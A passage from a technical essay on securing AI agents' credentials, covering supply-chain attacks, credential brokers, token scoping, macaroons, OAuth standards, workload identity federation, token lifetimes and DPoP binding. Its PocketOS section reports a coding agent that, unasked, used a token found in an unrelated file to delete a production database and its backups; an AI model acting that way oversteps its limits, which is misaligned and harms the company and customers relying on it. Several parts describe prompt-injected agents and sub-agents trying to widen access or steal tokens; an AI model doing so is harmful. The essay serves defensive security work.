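The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing the source code on GitHub. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an exposed API token. The token was exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process.

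LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI operates the registry and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations per minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version.

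There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems often install the same package many times a day. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that none of its own users were affected.

*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, says the attacker compromised one package "and got the keys to everything". The attack could have done more damage to gateways, but companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container for the gateway, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components. Many of the machines at risk instead belonged to people who had installed the package as part of other software.

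LiteLLM's developers replaced their credentials, hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate, and rebuilt their release process. They also stopped using long-lived tokens to publish on PyPI.

Hosting companies concentrate risk in a similar way, because they store credentials for many customers. Trend Micro describes an intrusion at Vercel that began around February 2026, when malware infected another company, Context.ai. The attackers used access tokens from Context.ai to enter Vercel's internal systems and exposed the environment variables of a reportedly limited number of customers' projects. Securing their own computers would not have protected those customers' keys.

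Without a broker, copies of the credentials are usually spread across laptops, build servers and sandboxes. If a company has *n* credentials in separate places, each with a probability *p* of being stolen in a given year, it should expect to lose *np* of them that year. If it moves them all to a broker that has a probability *q* of being compromised, and a compromise exposes every credential, it should expect to lose *nq*. With 20 credentials, *p* = 5% and *q* = 1%, the expected loss falls from one credential a year to 0.2.

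A broker has a 1% chance of losing all 20 credentials in the same year. If the credentials were kept in separate places and thefts were independent, that chance would be practically zero. Thefts are rarely independent, though. The program hidden in LiteLLM collected every credential it could find on a machine, so a developer with 20 keys on one laptop already risked losing them all at once, without a broker's protections. In a sandbox that contained only placeholders, the same program would have found no real credentials.

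A single broker is also easier to defend. Its owner can test it thoroughly, log every use of a credential, and fix a flaw once for all the agents that depend on it. A shared component can also attract a lot of outside testing. In a public challenge from August 18 to September 1, 2026, for example, Vercel offered researchers up to $50,000 for each serious flaw they found in its sandbox, from a total of $1 million. Yibelo found the Linux flaw through this challenge and reported it privately. The Linux fix helps other cloud companies too, because nearly all of them rely on the same code.

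Yibelo's main reasoning tool was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and attackers can use similar models to look for flaws in less carefully tested software. Most brokers for AI agents are new, and many companies write their own. At Anthropic, the standard sandbox components held up, but the proxy its engineers built failed. This supports using one well-tested broker, but relying on a broker for everything doesn't make it well tested.

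A company can also limit how many credentials any one broker holds. fnox loads only the secrets named in its rules, plus whatever it needs to fetch them. GitHub's Agentic Workflows keeps the model API key and the GitHub token in separate containers. The billing company could give its agent a broker with only the credentials for the billing task, so an attacker who defeated the broker would not also get the credentials for the payroll system.

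## Scope: limiting what a token may do

A broker keeps a token out of the sandbox but does not change what the token allows, so a developer also has to narrow the token's scope. The service that accepts the token enforces this scope and refuses any request outside it, no matter who sends the request.

Scope has four dimensions. The table applies them to the token with which the billing agent proposes its fix.

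| Dimension | Question | Billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | What may the holder do? | Upload a change and open a pull request |
| Resource | What may the holder do it to? | The billing repository |
| Audience | Which service accepts the token? | GitHub |
| Authority | Whose rights does the token carry? | The agent's, on behalf of one developer |

A token can be narrow in one way and broad in another. A read-only token for every repository in the company cannot damage any of them, but a thief could use it to copy them all.

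### Least privilege

The usual rule for choosing a scope is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also leaves investigators fewer programs to check when someone has misused a privilege.

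The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to most programs that existed in 1975. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so its owner can list the files it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so it may need a repository that the developer did not think to include. For example, the wrong invoice totals might come from a rounding function in a shared library stored in another repository. Without access to it, the agent gets stuck, and a developer who has dealt with this several times will be tempted to grant access to everything at the start.

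Token systems often fall short of two other principles from the same paper, fail-safe defaults and psychological acceptability. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. People soon notice a forgotten permission because it causes an error, but a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years. Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly.

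### The billing agent's rights on GitHub

The quickest way to give the agent access to GitHub is a classic personal access token. According to GitHub (2022), such a token can access every repository and organization that the developer can, and it need not expire. Its "repo" permission alone gives broad access to all data in private repositories.

GitHub introduced fine-grained personal access tokens in 2022 to replace its classic ones. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that each fine-grained token covers the resources of a single user or organization. The developer can limit it to particular repositories and permissions, and the organization's owners can require approval first.

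A GitHub App gives a program its own identity. The company installs the app and decides which repositories it may access and with what permissions. For each job, a trusted program then requests an installation token, which can be limited to fewer repositories and permissions. The request can name up to 500 repositories and set each permission separately, but the token cannot grant any access that the app itself lacks.

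| | Classic personal token with "repo" permission | Installation token for the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | All that the developer can access | The billing repository |
| Bug reports | Read and write | Read |
| Code | Read and write | Read and write |
| Pull requests | Read and write | Read and write |
| Collaborators and webhooks (automatic notices to other servers) | Can change them where the developer can | No access |

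In the earlier example, the agent copied customer records into a pull request on the public documentation repository. With the installation token, GitHub would reject that pull request. The agent could still put the records in a pull request on the billing repository, which only colleagues can read. The company would then have a privacy problem, but a much smaller one than a public leak.

Even the installation token allows more than the task requires. GitHub's permission to write code also covers releases and merges, and its permission to write pull requests covers merges too. With these permissions alone, a developer cannot let the agent propose a change without also letting it merge the change. The company has to add a repository rule that requires a colleague's approval before any merge.

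GitHub does require a separate permission to change the files that define a repository's automated jobs. An agent without that permission can edit the billing program but cannot rewrite the jobs that test and publish it, which often have their own credentials.

The defaults are less restrictive. If a program requests an installation token without listing repositories, the token covers every repository the installation can access. If the program doesn't list permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default. A developer who forgets to set either limit may not notice, because everything still works.

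#### Separate tokens for reading and writing

Using separate tokens to clone the code and upload the fix is safer than using one token for both. The agent needs only read access while it studies the customer's complaint, installs packages and runs tests, which is when an attacker's text or code is most likely to reach the sandbox. If a trusted program waits until the agent has finished, then obtains a write token and uploads the change itself, nothing in the sandbox ever has write access to GitHub.

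Under this arrangement, the agent cannot upload partial work or respond to GitHub's automated test results without going through the trusted program again. This is a minor inconvenience for a small bug fix, but for a project that takes days, the developer may reasonably decide to give the agent write access to one branch and rely on the review.

#### The database account

The same reasoning applies to the database. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that writes to a production system. For the billing task, an administrator could also limit the read-only account to the invoices table, which would keep a manipulated agent out of the customers table.

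But the invoices table contains every customer's invoices, and the task concerns only some of them. Most databases let an administrator define a view, a virtual table that shows selected rows, and grant access to that instead. Somebody has to define a view for each task, so many companies will grant access to the whole table.

### Narrowing a role for one session

Writing a new set of permissions for every task is tedious. Amazon's cloud, AWS, lets a developer write one set and cut it down each time. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. When the program asks for credentials, it can attach a session policy, a further list of what this session may do. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* defines the result as an intersection:

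*E* = *R* ∩ *S*

where *R* is the set of actions the role permits, *S* is the set the session policy permits, and *E* is what the credentials can actually do.

A session policy can limit the rights a session gets from its role, but it cannot add to them. In AWS's example, a role can list, read, write and delete the files in a storage folder called productionapp. The session policy allows only listing, reading and writing, so the session cannot delete anything. If the policy also allowed access to a second folder, the session would still have no access to it, because the role has none.

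The folder's owner can also attach a policy to it. AWS describes one that denies deletion to everyone, including programs whose role allows it. An explicit denial always takes precedence, so if *D* is the set of denied actions, the session can perform only the actions in (*R* ∩ *S*) − *D*. The owner can therefore protect important data without checking every role in the company.

A session policy is optional, so the developer must trust the program that requests the credentials. If the agent made the request, a prompt injection could cause it to omit the policy. The same applies to GitHub Apps, because whoever holds the app's private key can request a token for everything the app can reach. The broker or another trusted program outside the sandbox should hold the private key and request the session credentials.

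### Tying a token to one service

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. An authorization server gets the user's consent and issues the token, and the service that holds the data accepts it. One authorization server often issues tokens for many services.

If a token does not specify its audience, a service that receives it may be able to use it elsewhere. Suppose the company's login system issues a token that both the invoice service and the payroll service accept, and the agent sends it to the invoice service. An attacker who has taken over the invoice service can present the same token to payroll, which cannot tell that it came from the invoice service instead of the agent.

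RFC 8707, a 2020 addition to OAuth, defines resource indicators, which help limit a token to a particular service. When the agent's software requests a token, it includes the address of the service it will contact. The authorization server can then issue a token that names this service as its audience. Every other service should reject the token, but this protection depends on each service checking the audience. It also does not prevent misuse at the intended service, which will carry out any request the token permits.

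OAuth originally described permitted operations with a list of short labels, such as "read" or "payments". Labels work poorly for specific permissions, like reading one folder and writing to one file in another. RFC 9396, from 2023, lets a program send a structured description instead, with fields for the type of access, the actions, the locations and the particular item. For the billing task, the description could request permission to read one invoice by number. But developers can use this only where both the authorization server and the invoice service support it.

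The MCP specification has relied on audiences since June 2025. The agent's software must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other service. The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to another service. If a company's MCP server for bug reports needs to call GitHub, it must obtain a separate token for GitHub.

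Passthrough saves the server's developer from managing a second credential, but it requires a token that works on both the MCP server and GitHub. An attacker who controls one of them could use the token on the other. GitHub's records would also show only the agent's token, not that the MCP server had sent the request.

### Macaroons

GitHub and AWS narrow a token by issuing a new one, so a program that wants to pass on part of its access has to contact the issuer. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token, called a macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions to it without contacting anyone.

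A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and one signature. The service that issues it keeps a secret key *k* and calculates the first signature from the identifier with HMAC, the same function that AWS uses for signed requests:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*)

To add a restriction *c*₁, the holder uses the existing signature as the key for the next one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁)

The general rule is *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ). The new macaroon contains all the restrictions but only the latest signature.

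When the service receives a request, it looks up *k* from the identifier, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signature in the token. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction, so adding a restriction can never widen access. If one restriction allows reading and writing and a later one allows only reading, the holder can only read.

Suppose the billing agent asks a sub-agent, a second agent that handles part of the work, to search the code for places that calculate invoice totals. The sub-agent has no need to change anything. If the code were on a service that accepts macaroons, the two agents could hold these tokens:

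| Holder | Restrictions | Signature in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent | *c*₁: billing repository only | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) |
| Sub-agent | *c*₁, and *c*₂: read only | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) |

If the sub-agent reads a file with malicious instructions, it might try to get write access by deleting *c*₂ from its token. The service would then calculate *s*₁ and find that it does not match *s*₂. To make the shortened token valid, the sub-agent would need *s*₁, the key that produced *s*₂, but HMAC prevents anyone from recovering a key from its result. Changing the wording of *c*₂ fails for the same reason. López-Alt (2013) studied these properties formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* and, according to Birgisson and colleagues, proved three versions of the design secure.

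The proofs cover the token, not where an agent stores it. If both agents share a sandbox, the sub-agent may be able to read the stronger token from the billing agent's files. The billing agent also has to add the restriction, and if it is prompt-injected, it might pass on its full token instead. Even so, no sub-agent could gain more access than the billing agent had.

A restriction can also require another service's confirmation. In the billing task, the company might require a colleague to approve the upload. The restriction contains two encrypted copies of a fresh key. The approval service can decrypt one copy, and it uses the key to sign a confirmation once the colleague has agreed. The service that holds the code can decrypt the other copy, because that copy is encrypted with a signature the service can recalculate. It can then use the key to check the confirmation, so the two services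 never have to communicate with each other.

Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older systems based on public-key certificates can express equally complex restrictions. They claim only that macaroons are faster and easier to adopt. They also acknowledge that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, since checking requires the secret key and anyone with that key could create new tokens.

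Adoption has been a problem too. Madden (2024) notes that macaroons have no official standard and that programmers do not much like the library that serves as the unofficial one. GitHub does not support macaroons, so a developer cannot add a restriction to an ordinary GitHub token as they could to a macaroon. But a company could write its own broker that keeps the real GitHub token, issues macaroons to its agents and checks them on each request. The agents could then delegate work with weaker tokens.

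### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software with which car rental companies manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this account:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.
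2. It found that a credential did not match, and decided on its own to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent a single request to Railway's API. The database and the backups stored with it were gone in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names. Crane did not know that it could also delete data, and says the company would never have stored it if anyone had known.

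Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine and that this token had the widest access Railway offers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every one of them was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway offers four kinds of access:

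| Kind of access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | Specific permissions that a user grants to an outside application |

Crane and Abdelwahab are both partly right. Railway could limit a token to one project or environment, contrary to Crane's claim. But its three kinds of token differ only in the resources they cover. By Abdelwahab's own description, only OAuth, which Railway designed for outside applications, limits what the holder may do. Railway does not seem to have offered a token that could change only domain names.

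PocketOS needed a limit on the operations the token allowed, because restricting it to narrower resources might not have saved the database. If the domain names belonged to the production system, as seems likely, even the narrowest token that worked for them would have covered the production environment and could probably have been used to delete the volume. A token for the staging environment would have been safe, but it would not have worked for the domain names.

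No attacker was involved, and nobody had intended the agent to use this token. A sandbox that hid the file or a broker that reserved the token for the program that manages domain names would have prevented the deletion. When asked why it had acted, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Whether or not that was the real reason, a person could easily have made the same guess, since people tend to assume that a token's limits match its purpose.

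Railway's token page is a clear case of poor psychological acceptability, since Abdelwahab admits that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway planned to redesign the page. It also changed its API so that deleted data can be recovered for 48 hours, as was already possible for deletions through the website. This helps with mistakes that scoping can't prevent, because some tokens need permission to delete data.

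### Does narrow scoping underestimate the model?

Anthropic moved the tokens in Managed Agents out of the sandbox instead of relying on limiting their scope. Its engineers explained that narrowing a token "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that Claude keeps getting smarter.

A scope can allow more than a developer expects, because the developer judges it by imagining what someone might do with it. A seemingly harmless token that can only read the billing repository also gives access to the database if an old version of a file contains the database password. Permission to upload code can become permission to run it if an automated job tests each change. Every step in such a chain is permitted, and a more capable model will find more chains. OpenAI's agents did something similar with their shared package login.

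A broker depends on the same assumption. An agent that cannot read a token can still ask the broker to send any request that the broker's rules and the token allow. It can read the old file, find the password and continue without seeing the GitHub token. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that Corvic's vault has the same limit. If PocketOS had given its agent brokered access to Railway with the same token, the deletion request would have gone to the right host with a valid credential and deleted the database just as quickly.

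Anthropic's argument is a sound reason not to leave a token in the sandbox just because its scope is narrow. The developer may have misjudged what an attacker could do with the token, and a thief would have until it expires to find out. Narrowing the scope is still useful because the service enforces it, so a more capable model cannot write with a read-only token unless it finds a flaw in the service or another credential. During the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, very capable agents stole one worker's temporary credentials but could not use them to read secrets elsewhere.

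Anthropic's products combine brokering with narrow scope. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a token with reduced rights for that session. Which measure a company should put first depends on what it fears most. Brokering protects better against an outsider who wants to take a credential and keep it. A narrow scope usually protects better against an agent that makes a confident mistake, as at PocketOS, because the mistaken request comes from the session that is supposed to have access.

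### Whose authority the token carries

An agent's token can carry the agent's own rights or those of the person the agent works for. Saltzer and Schroeder call an entity that can hold rights a principal, and describe it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. If the agent uses the developer's identity, the developer is accountable for whatever the agent does.

Letting the agent act as the user has the great advantage of limiting it to what the user can see and do. But the user's full access is normally far more than the task requires. GitHub will also record the agent's actions under the developer's name. If the agent misbehaves, the company may have to revoke a token that the developer also uses for other work.

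An agent with its own identity can have a short list of rights, and the company can track its actions and revoke its access separately from any user's. But this identity can expose data when the agent's users have different rights. Suppose the agent can read payroll records because the personnel department uses it, and a salesperson asks it what a colleague earns. The agent's request is valid, so the payroll system returns the salary. This is another case of the confused deputy, and it can happen without prompt injection.

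An AWS role can let an agent do more than its user is allowed to do. When a program takes on a role, AWS checks the role's permissions and ignores those of the original caller. A company that gives its agent one broad role therefore has to add the user's limits itself, for instance through a session policy.

Anthropic's engineers expect the answer may be "a blend of the two". One simple blend is another intersection, in which the agent may do only what both it and its user are allowed to do. The salesperson's request then fails because the salesperson has no access to payroll. A request to delete the billing repository fails because the agent is not allowed to delete repositories, even if the developer is.

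#### Carrying two identities in one token

For the intersection to work, a service has to know both identities. RFC 8693, a 2020 standard for token exchange, provides a way to do this. The agent's software sends the authorization server two tokens, one that represents the user and one that represents the agent, and receives a new one in return. The standard distinguishes two results:

- **Impersonation:** the new token names only the user, and the service cannot tell that an agent is involved.
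- **Delegation:** the new token names the user as its subject and the agent as the actor, so the service can check and record both.

Delegation is the better choice for most agents, but exchanging a token does not automatically narrow it. The software can request a smaller scope or a particular audience, and the authorization server decides what to grant. A company that wants the intersection has to configure the server to calculate it.

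If the billing agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, another exchange can add the sub-agent to the token and keep the billing agent in the record. However, the service may use only the user and the current actor to decide on access, and earlier actors are listed only for information. In a macaroon, by contrast, every restriction that an earlier holder added remains in force.

Agent identity has no agreed standard yet. Anthropic's engineers call for common standards and refer companies to a project on agent identity and authorization at NIST, the US standards agency. They also recommend the 2026 guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre with its American and British counterparts.

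The choice of identity can unexpectedly change who has to review the agent's work. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, so if the billing agent opens its pull request as the developer, a second person has to review the fix. Opening it as a GitHub App makes the records clearer, but it also lets the developer who assigned the task approve the change alone, unless the company requires another reviewer.

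## Lifetime and binding: when and where a stolen token still works

A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. The token's lifetime limits how long the thief can use it, and binding limits where they can use it from.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

Most leaked secrets keep working for years. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* tracks secrets that were working when the company, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, detected them in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

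Of the leaked secrets detected in 2025, 77% still worked when GitGuardian tested them. If these secrets are comparable to the older ones, owners who don't revoke a leaked secret within the first year rarely do so later. GitGuardian says teams put off replacing secrets because doing so can break a production system.

These figures cover only secrets that a scanner can test, and GitGuardian says providers offer no way to test about 46% of critical ones. The figures also come from public leaks, which a scanner can report to the owner. The owner of a key stolen from a sandbox may never learn of the theft and so has even less reason to revoke it, but a key with an expiry date will stop working even if nobody notices the theft.

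### Exchanging an identity for a token

If a token expires every hour, a program has to keep obtaining new ones. Using a permanent key to obtain them would bring back the original problem of a stolen credential that keeps working. Workload identity federation removes the need for that key. The platform running the workload, a program that runs without a person logged in, issues a signed statement of the workload's identity, called an identity token. Another service then exchanges the identity token for a temporary access token.

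These statements usually follow OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard built on OAuth. Each is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed list of named fields called claims.

Suppose the billing agent runs as a job in GitHub Actions and uses Claude. GitHub's Agentic Workflows accepts either an API key or federation for this. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the preparation. The company registers GitHub as an issuer of identity tokens, creates a service account (an identity for the program), and writes a rule that says which jobs may act as that account. Each run then goes as follows:

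1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token.
2. GitHub signs a JWT. According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, the claim *iss* names the issuer, *aud* names the intended recipient, and *sub* identifies the subject, typically by its repository and branch. Other claims give details such as the workflow and the run.
3. The job sends the JWT to Anthropic, along with the IDs of the rule and the service account.
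4. Anthropic checks the signature with GitHub's public keys, and then checks the issuer and the times. By default, it rejects an identity token with a total lifetime of more than one hour, according to Anthropic's *WIF reference*.
5. Anthropic compares the claims with the rule. The rule might require the billing repository and its main branch.
6. Anthropic returns an access token, which the job sends with each call to the model. The job's software repeats the exchange before the token expires.

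The company doesn't have to store a key for any of these steps. GitHub knows which job is asking because it started the job.

The access token's lifetime *T* depends on the rule and on the identity token:

*T* = max(60 seconds, min(*R*, 2*r*))

where *R* is the lifetime set in the rule and *r* is the time the identity token has left. In GitHub's example, an identity token expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. If the job presents it immediately, the access token lasts ten minutes, even though the rule allows an hour by default. The cap prevents an access token from long outliving the identity behind it.

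Other companies offer the same kind of exchange. OpenAI accepts a signed JWT or, for its API, a certificate. SPIRE, a program that issues identities to a company's own software, is another common source of identity tokens. According to Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE*, these expire so quickly by default that they need continuous replacement. The companies' documentation gives these lifetimes:

| Credential | Usual lifetime | Permitted range |
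|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions identity token | 5 minutes in GitHub's example | Not stated |
| SPIRE identity token | 5 minutes | The operator chooses, but Anthropic accepts at most 1 hour by default |
| Anthropic access token | 1 hour, or less under the cap | 1 minute to 24 hours |
| AWS temporary credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to a maximum of 1–12 hours, depending on the role |
| GitHub Actions job token | Until the job ends | Up to 6 hours on GitHub's own machines |

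The last two rows come from AWS's documentation and from GitHub's page on the token that every job receives automatically.

#### What the exchange depends on

Anthropic warns that federation is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider". It also depends on how carefully the company writes the rule that decides which jobs to accept. GitHub uses the same issuer name for all its customers, so a rule that checked only the issuer would accept a job from a stranger's repository. Anthropic refuses to create such a rule, but it cannot detect one that is merely broader than the company intended.

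Names in a rule can also go out of date. For repositories created after July 15, 2026, GitHub includes permanent ID numbers in the default *sub* claim, presumably to stop someone who takes over an abandoned name from inheriting its access.

Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* promises "no static Anthropic credentials to create, rotate, or leak". The access token that replaces the permanent key is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it until it expires. Developers also have to remove the old API key, because if an environment variable still contains it, Anthropic's software uses the key and ignores federation without a warning. Anthropic advises developers to confirm which credential a program is using, remove the variable everywhere and then revoke the key.

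The exchange doesn't keep an attacker out if code in the sandbox can perform it. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* explains that any Google Cloud machine that can reach the metadata service can request an identity token. If the sandbox can reach that service, an injected script can request an identity token and exchange it. The harness or another trusted program should therefore make the exchange outside the sandbox.

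### What a short lifetime prevents

Suppose a token works for a time *L*, and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment in that period. On average, the thief has *L*/2 left to use it. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

An attack that takes time *t* can finish only if the token has at least that much time left. The share of thefts that leave enough time is

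max(0, 1 − *t*/*L*)

| Token lifetime | Attack lasting 10 seconds | Attack lasting 10 minutes | Attack lasting 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 99.98% | 98.6% | 0% |
| 90 days | Nearly 100% | 99.99% | 98.9% |

Expiry limits how long a thief can keep using a stolen token, but it does little to stop an attack that takes seconds. Replacing a 90-day key with a one-hour token stops every attack that takes a day, but only about 0.3% of those that take ten seconds. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. To stop half of ten-second attacks, a token would have to expire after 20 seconds, which is less than the shortest lifetime Anthropic allows.

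In the Cline theft, a one-hour token would have expired long before the company revoked the stolen one, but the thief could still have used it to publish a package, which takes less than a minute.

Theft is often more likely at some points in a token's lifetime than at others. A malicious package that runs while the agent is setting up its sandbox can copy a token that is only seconds old, which gives the thief almost the whole lifetime to use it. A short-lived token found in last month's logs has already expired. Expiry is therefore most useful against slow leaks through logs, stored prompts and Git histories, where a thief could find a permanent key years later and still use it.

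An attacker can also sustain a long attack with short-lived tokens. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents kept collecting new credentials, so they did not need any one of them to last for the whole attack. If a token's scope lets its holder create other credentials, a thief may need only a few seconds to replace a short-lived token with a permanent one.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

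A short lifetime can interrupt legitimate work. *Do not attempt to revoke token if it already expired* (mithunpandey, 2023) describes a GitHub Actions job that created a GitHub App token and ran for more than an hour. At the end, the job tried to revoke the token and failed with an error because the token had already expired. This was harmless, but if a billing agent spent 90 minutes on tests, it couldn't use its original token to upload the fix.

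The simplest solution is to request the token just before it is needed. This works well when a trusted program uploads the fix after the agent has finished. A longer lifetime also works, but it gives a thief more time to use a stolen token. An agent that needs access throughout a long task has to renew its token.

Anthropic's software tries to renew an access token 120 seconds before it expires. If that fails, the software keeps using the old token and reports an error only if renewal is still failing 30 seconds before expiry, so an outage of up to about 90 seconds causes no interruption. A longer outage could soon stop an agent that uses ten-minute tokens, which need renewing about every eight minutes, but would probably not affect one that uses 12-hour tokens.

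#### Refresh tokens

OAuth programs often use a refresh token, a second and usually longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. If the refresh token is in the sandbox, a thief can copy it and get new access tokens from another machine, so the short lifetime of each access token offers little protection.

After a user logs in interactively, Anthropic's software saves the access token and refresh token in a credentials file. Only the user's account can read the file, but an unsandboxed agent often runs under that account. With federation, there is no refresh token to save, but if the platform keeps writing fresh identity tokens to a file in the sandbox, any script that can read the file can keep exchanging them for new access tokens.

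A broker can hold the refresh token and renew the access token outside the sandbox, without exposing either token to the agent's code. This part of a broker also needs testing, and Kenney and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could capture a refresh token from Corvic's vault.

#### An attacker who stays

Renewal also helps an attacker who remains in the sandbox, because a background script can copy each new token as it arrives. If a session lasts eight hours and each token lasts one hour, an attacker present from the start can have access for up to nine hours. Reducing the token's lifetime to five minutes would shorten that by only 55 minutes.

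In this case, session length matters more than token lifetime. The developer has to stop the agent and discard the sandbox, along with any saved copy of its files that might contain the script. Issuing a new token to the same sandbox would give that token to the attacker.

### When revocation is slow

A company that discovers a theft may not be able to revoke the token immediately. Some services check each token with the server that issued it, so they soon stop accepting a revoked token. Others check only the signature and the expiry time. This is faster and still works if the issuing server is down, but these services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

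Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack channels, uses identity tokens that nobody can revoke. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* says the tokens last ten minutes and that Anthropic has no revocation list for services to check. It advises the receiving service to allow up to 60 seconds for differences between clocks, so a stolen token might work for 11 minutes.

The delay can be longer if a service has already exchanged the identity token for its own credential. When an administrator removes Claude Tag's access to an AWS role, Claude stops using the role within about a minute, but AWS still accepts credentials from earlier exchanges until they expire, normally an hour after they were issued. Anthropic keeps these credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, so an injected script cannot have copied them, but an attacker who had compromised the proxy could keep using them.

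If the owner discovers a theft after time *d* and the service takes a further time *v* to apply the revocation, the thief has access for

min(*e*, *d* + *v*)

where *e* is the time the token had left when the thief copied it. For a permanent key, *e* has no limit, so everything depends on how quickly people notice and respond. For a ten-minute token, *e* is so small that revocation hardly matters. Anthropic's decision not to offer revocation is reasonable for tokens this short, but it would be a serious weakness for tokens that lasted a month.

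### Binding a token to a key

Binding a token can stop a thief who uses it immediately, which expiry cannot. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an internet standard published as RFC 9449, describes a way to tie a token to a cryptographic key.

The client (the program that will use the token) creates a key pair. It signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. When the client requests an access token, it includes a signed statement called a proof. The authorization server then issues a token tied to that public key, and the client must sign a new proof for every request it makes with the token.

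Suppose the company's invoice service supports DPoP and the billing agent looks up an invoice. The proof is a JWT with these fields:

| Field | Content | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| *typ* | The fixed value "dpop+jwt" | Keeps an attacker from passing off a JWT made for another purpose |
| *alg* | The signature algorithm | Lets the service reject unsigned proofs and unsuitable algorithms |
| *jwk* | The client's public key | Lets the service check the signature |
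| *jti* | A unique identifier | Lets the service detect a second use of the same proof |
| *htm* | The type of request, such as GET for reading | Prevents use of the proof for another type, such as a deletion |
| *htu* | The address of the request | Prevents use of the proof at another address |
| *iat* | The time the client created the proof | Lets the service reject old proofs |
| *ath* | A hash (a short fingerprint) of the access token | Prevents use of the proof with a different token |
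| *nonce* | A recent, unpredictable value from the server, if it supplied one | Prevents an attacker from preparing proofs far in advance |

If the access token is itself a JWT, it has a matching field called *cnf* (confirmation), which contains *jkt*, a hash of the client's public key. For other kinds of token, the service can ask the authorization server for the hash.

The service checks the proof's signature with the key in *jwk* and checks that the key's hash matches *jkt*. A thief who has only the access token can create another key pair and sign a proof with it, but that key's hash won't match *jkt*. If the thief puts the client's public key in the proof instead, the hash will match but the signature check will fail.

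Stealing a proof along with the token does not help much, because the proof works for only one type of request at one address. Fett and colleagues also advise services to accept it for only seconds or minutes. A service can record each *jti* value and reject any repeat, but this is harder for a large service that runs on many machines, because all the machines would have to share the record.

A proof does not cover the request's body, and *htu* leaves out any query parameters. If the invoice number is a query parameter, a proof signed for one invoice also matches a request for another. The encrypted connection normally stops outsiders from changing the invoice number, but it would not stop a malicious program that handled the request before encryption.

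DPoP also works only if the service supports it. A service that doesn't will probably ignore the extra field and accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token. For such services, an authorization server can bind the refresh token alone. A thief could then use a stolen access token until it expired, but could not renew it without the key.

### Binding a token to a certificate

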